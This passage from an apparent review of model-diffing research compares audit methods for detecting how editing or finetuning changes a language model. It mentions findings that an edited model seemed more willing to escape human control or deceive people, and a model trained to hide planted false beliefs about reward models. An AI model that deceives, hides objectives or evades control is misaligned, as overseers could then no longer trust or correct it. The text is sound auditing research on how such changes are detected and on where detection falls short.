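| Drifts to politics in Belarus, Albania or the USSR | 4 | 15 | 11 |
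| Repeats or contradicts itself, or loses the thread | 3 | 2 | 10 |
| More readily justifies or admits harm or deception | 7 | 1 | 0 |

The political drift is the most striking difference. Given the start of a sentence about an actor, the original model usually listed films and television roles, with some errors. The edited model often described the actor as an exile, a political prisoner or the winner of a human-rights award. The description of this difference had an AUC of 0.88 on its own topic, but only 0.56 on other topics.

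Two of the edits are plausible sources of the drift. One replaced the theatre director Abel Seyler's last place of residence with Tirana, the capital of Albania, and another replaced Mohammad Naseem's with Tajikistan, a former Soviet republic. Pope and colleagues infer from this match that the edits affected unrelated answers. The inference is reasonable, although none of the edits mentions Belarus or human rights. Repeating the edits with, say, Lima and Portugal as the new answers would test it directly. If the explanation is right, the drift should move to South America and southern Europe.

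They also suggest that the quizzes and questionnaires come from the question format of the zsRE edits. This is less convincing, because zsRE questions have single facts as answers and don't use rating scales. Most of these descriptions came from persona prompts, which already resemble a survey. The edits may have strengthened a tendency that such prompts encourage in a model without chat training.

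The evidence for a moral shift is the weakest of the four. Pope and colleagues report details for three categories in which the edited model seemed more willing to escape human control, pursue large ambitions at any cost, or deceive people for a good purpose. The AUCs were 0.58, 0.60 and 0.58, near the lowest values that passed. The description about escaping control was no better than chance on other topics. In all three categories, the yes-or-no score moved very slightly towards less agreement with the behaviour, which doesn't support the claim that the edited model had become more dangerous.

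The edited model may also have suffered general damage. Ten of the roughly 13 confirmed descriptions from TruthfulQA mention repetition, contradictions or incoherence, and all ten also support the theme of political drift. In the study by Li and colleagues, ten ROME edits were enough to disable one model but not another, so ten may be close to the limit for Llama-3-8B. Pope and colleagues did not include a model with a single edit in their comparison, so their results are evidence only about a short series of edits. Running the audit after each of the ten edits would show whether the drift appears before the model starts to lose coherence.

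### What a confirmed description establishes

Pope and colleagues count a description as passing if it helps another model tell which of the two models wrote an answer. They caution that a passing description may still contain false clauses or fail to give the cause.

A simple calculation shows how a false clause can pass. Suppose that 30% of the edited model's answers mention Albania and none of the original model's do. GPT-5 writes that the edited model "brings up Albania and is more willing to lie", but the second part is false. The rating model recognizes the 30% and has to guess about the rest. If it picks the right answer from each pair that includes a mention of Albania and half of the others, the AUC is

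$$0.3 \times 1 + 0.7 \times 0.5 = 0.65.$$

With 200 ratings, this is enough to pass even at the strictest threshold. The description is confirmed, and the false clause with it.

Real descriptions are open to the same problem because they combine many clues. The one about deceiving people for a good purpose also mentions religious and psychological language, and the ratings may reflect that language instead. An auditor could check a single clause by removing the others and repeating the blind test. Pope and colleagues did something similar with short summaries of some descriptions, but most of the summaries still combined several claims. They propose testing the themes separately in future work.

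Many confirmed descriptions repeat the same finding in different topics, so their number is not a count of side effects either. The number also depends on which model does the rating. In one comparison, the average for the edited model over the three prompt collections was 29 with Qwen, 14 with a Gemini model and 17 with GPT-5-nano. For unlearning, the average was 3.3 with Qwen and less than one with either of the others. Distillation came out as the largest change and unlearning as the smallest with all three rating models, so this order is more reliable than any of the counts. Even with the same rating model, the count for the edited model on persona prompts varied between runs, with an average of 41 and a standard deviation of 12.

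The audit is likely to miss rare failures. If a failure occurs in 1% of the changed model's answers, the 20 answers given to GPT-5 have an 82% chance of not including it. Even if GPT-5 did describe the failure, only about one of the changed model's 100 answers in the blind test would show it, too few to confirm it. The audit also uses ordinary prompts and single answers, so it can miss failures that only a hostile user would provoke or that develop over a conversation.

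The method is cheap, however. Fees for the language models that write and rate the descriptions averaged about 9 cents per description. For the edited model, they were about 10 cents, so a run of 200 descriptions cost around $20, not counting the computing needed to generate the answers.

### Other ways to compare two versions

*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) tested two methods that compare only what the models write. In the first, a language model notes the differences between the two models' answers to each prompt, and the method groups similar notes and summarizes each group. The second runs all the answers through a separate model and looks for internal features that are active more often for one model's answers than for the other's. Both used 1,000 prompts that people had sent to a chatbot.

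Researchers had trained each of the two changed models to differ from its original in a known way. Both methods detected that the model trained on risky financial advice gave harmful advice, but they missed that the other had learned to assume the user is a woman. Kempf and colleagues later found that this model had never expressed the assumption in its answers to these prompts, so comparing those answers could not have revealed it. The methods did detect side effects of its training, as its answers were shorter and less detailed than the original's, and sometimes repetitive.

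Kempf and colleagues also report how often each description applies and, when it does, how often it points to the right model. These two figures suit rare differences better than a single AUC does. For harmful advice, they were 3.4% and 100%. If the answers without harmful advice gave no other clue, a difference this rare would have an AUC of about 0.52 and would probably fail the test by Pope and colleagues, even though it may be the difference that matters most to a developer.

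A change can also be present in a model's probabilities without reaching its text. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, compare the logits that the two models give to every possible next token $v$ after the same text $x$:

$$\Delta^{v}(x) = \ell^{v}_{\text{changed}}(x) - \ell^{v}_{\text{original}}(x).$$

With their recommended settings, they do this at 30 positions in each of 1,000 ordinary texts. At each position they record the 100 tokens whose logits rose most, then rank all tokens by how often each appears on these lists. A token can rank highly even if it remains too improbable for the model to write.

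They tried this on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model that others had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, and then to hide them. The highest-ranked tokens included words related to at least a third of the beliefs. For example, "chocolate" appeared because of a belief that reward models prefer recipes containing it, though the word alone doesn't reveal what the model believes about chocolate. The choice of texts matters here too. Words for colours, which relate to a belief about answers in Spanish, appeared when Kocher and colleagues used Spanish or multilingual texts. The method might also detect the raised logits after an edit like the one to the Louvre, but only if the texts contain something that triggers the edit.

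Other methods compare the models' activations. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) averaged the difference between the two models' activations over the first few tokens of 10,000 random web texts. They translated this average into related words and also used it as a steering vector, which made the changed model write text similar to its training data. An AI agent that received these results and could send five prompts to both models identified the broad aim of the training for 91% of 33 models. Agents without the results did so for only 39%, even with 50 prompts.

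This success depended on how narrow the training was. When Minder and colleagues mixed an equal amount of unrelated text into the training data, no agent's average grade exceeded 2 out of 5, the grade for recognizing the general topic. Kocher and colleagues' method did better on such mixtures, presumably because it can use small changes in improbable tokens.

Internal comparisons can also produce false alarms. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a feature found in only one of the models may be an artefact of the method, and that its presence does not prove the model uses it. In *Delta-Crosscoder*, Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026) therefore tested their features by steering with them. In ten models with one to nine billion parameters, they found features that strengthened or weakened the behaviour that the training had introduced.

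Results on planted changes also depend on how researchers plant them. In *The Model Organism Lottery*, Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026) used seven training methods to teach models with about one billion parameters three harmless quirks, such as a preference for Italian food. They adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk showed it about equally often. Even so, how well four tools that examine a model's internals detected the same quirk varied widely with the training method. Quirks were often harder to find when the researchers built them into the model's regular training, and much harder when the model learned them from another model's answers.

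All the known changes in these comparisons came from training. ROME edits and steering vectors may affect what a model writes differently, so a detection rate measured on trained models may not apply to edited or steered ones.
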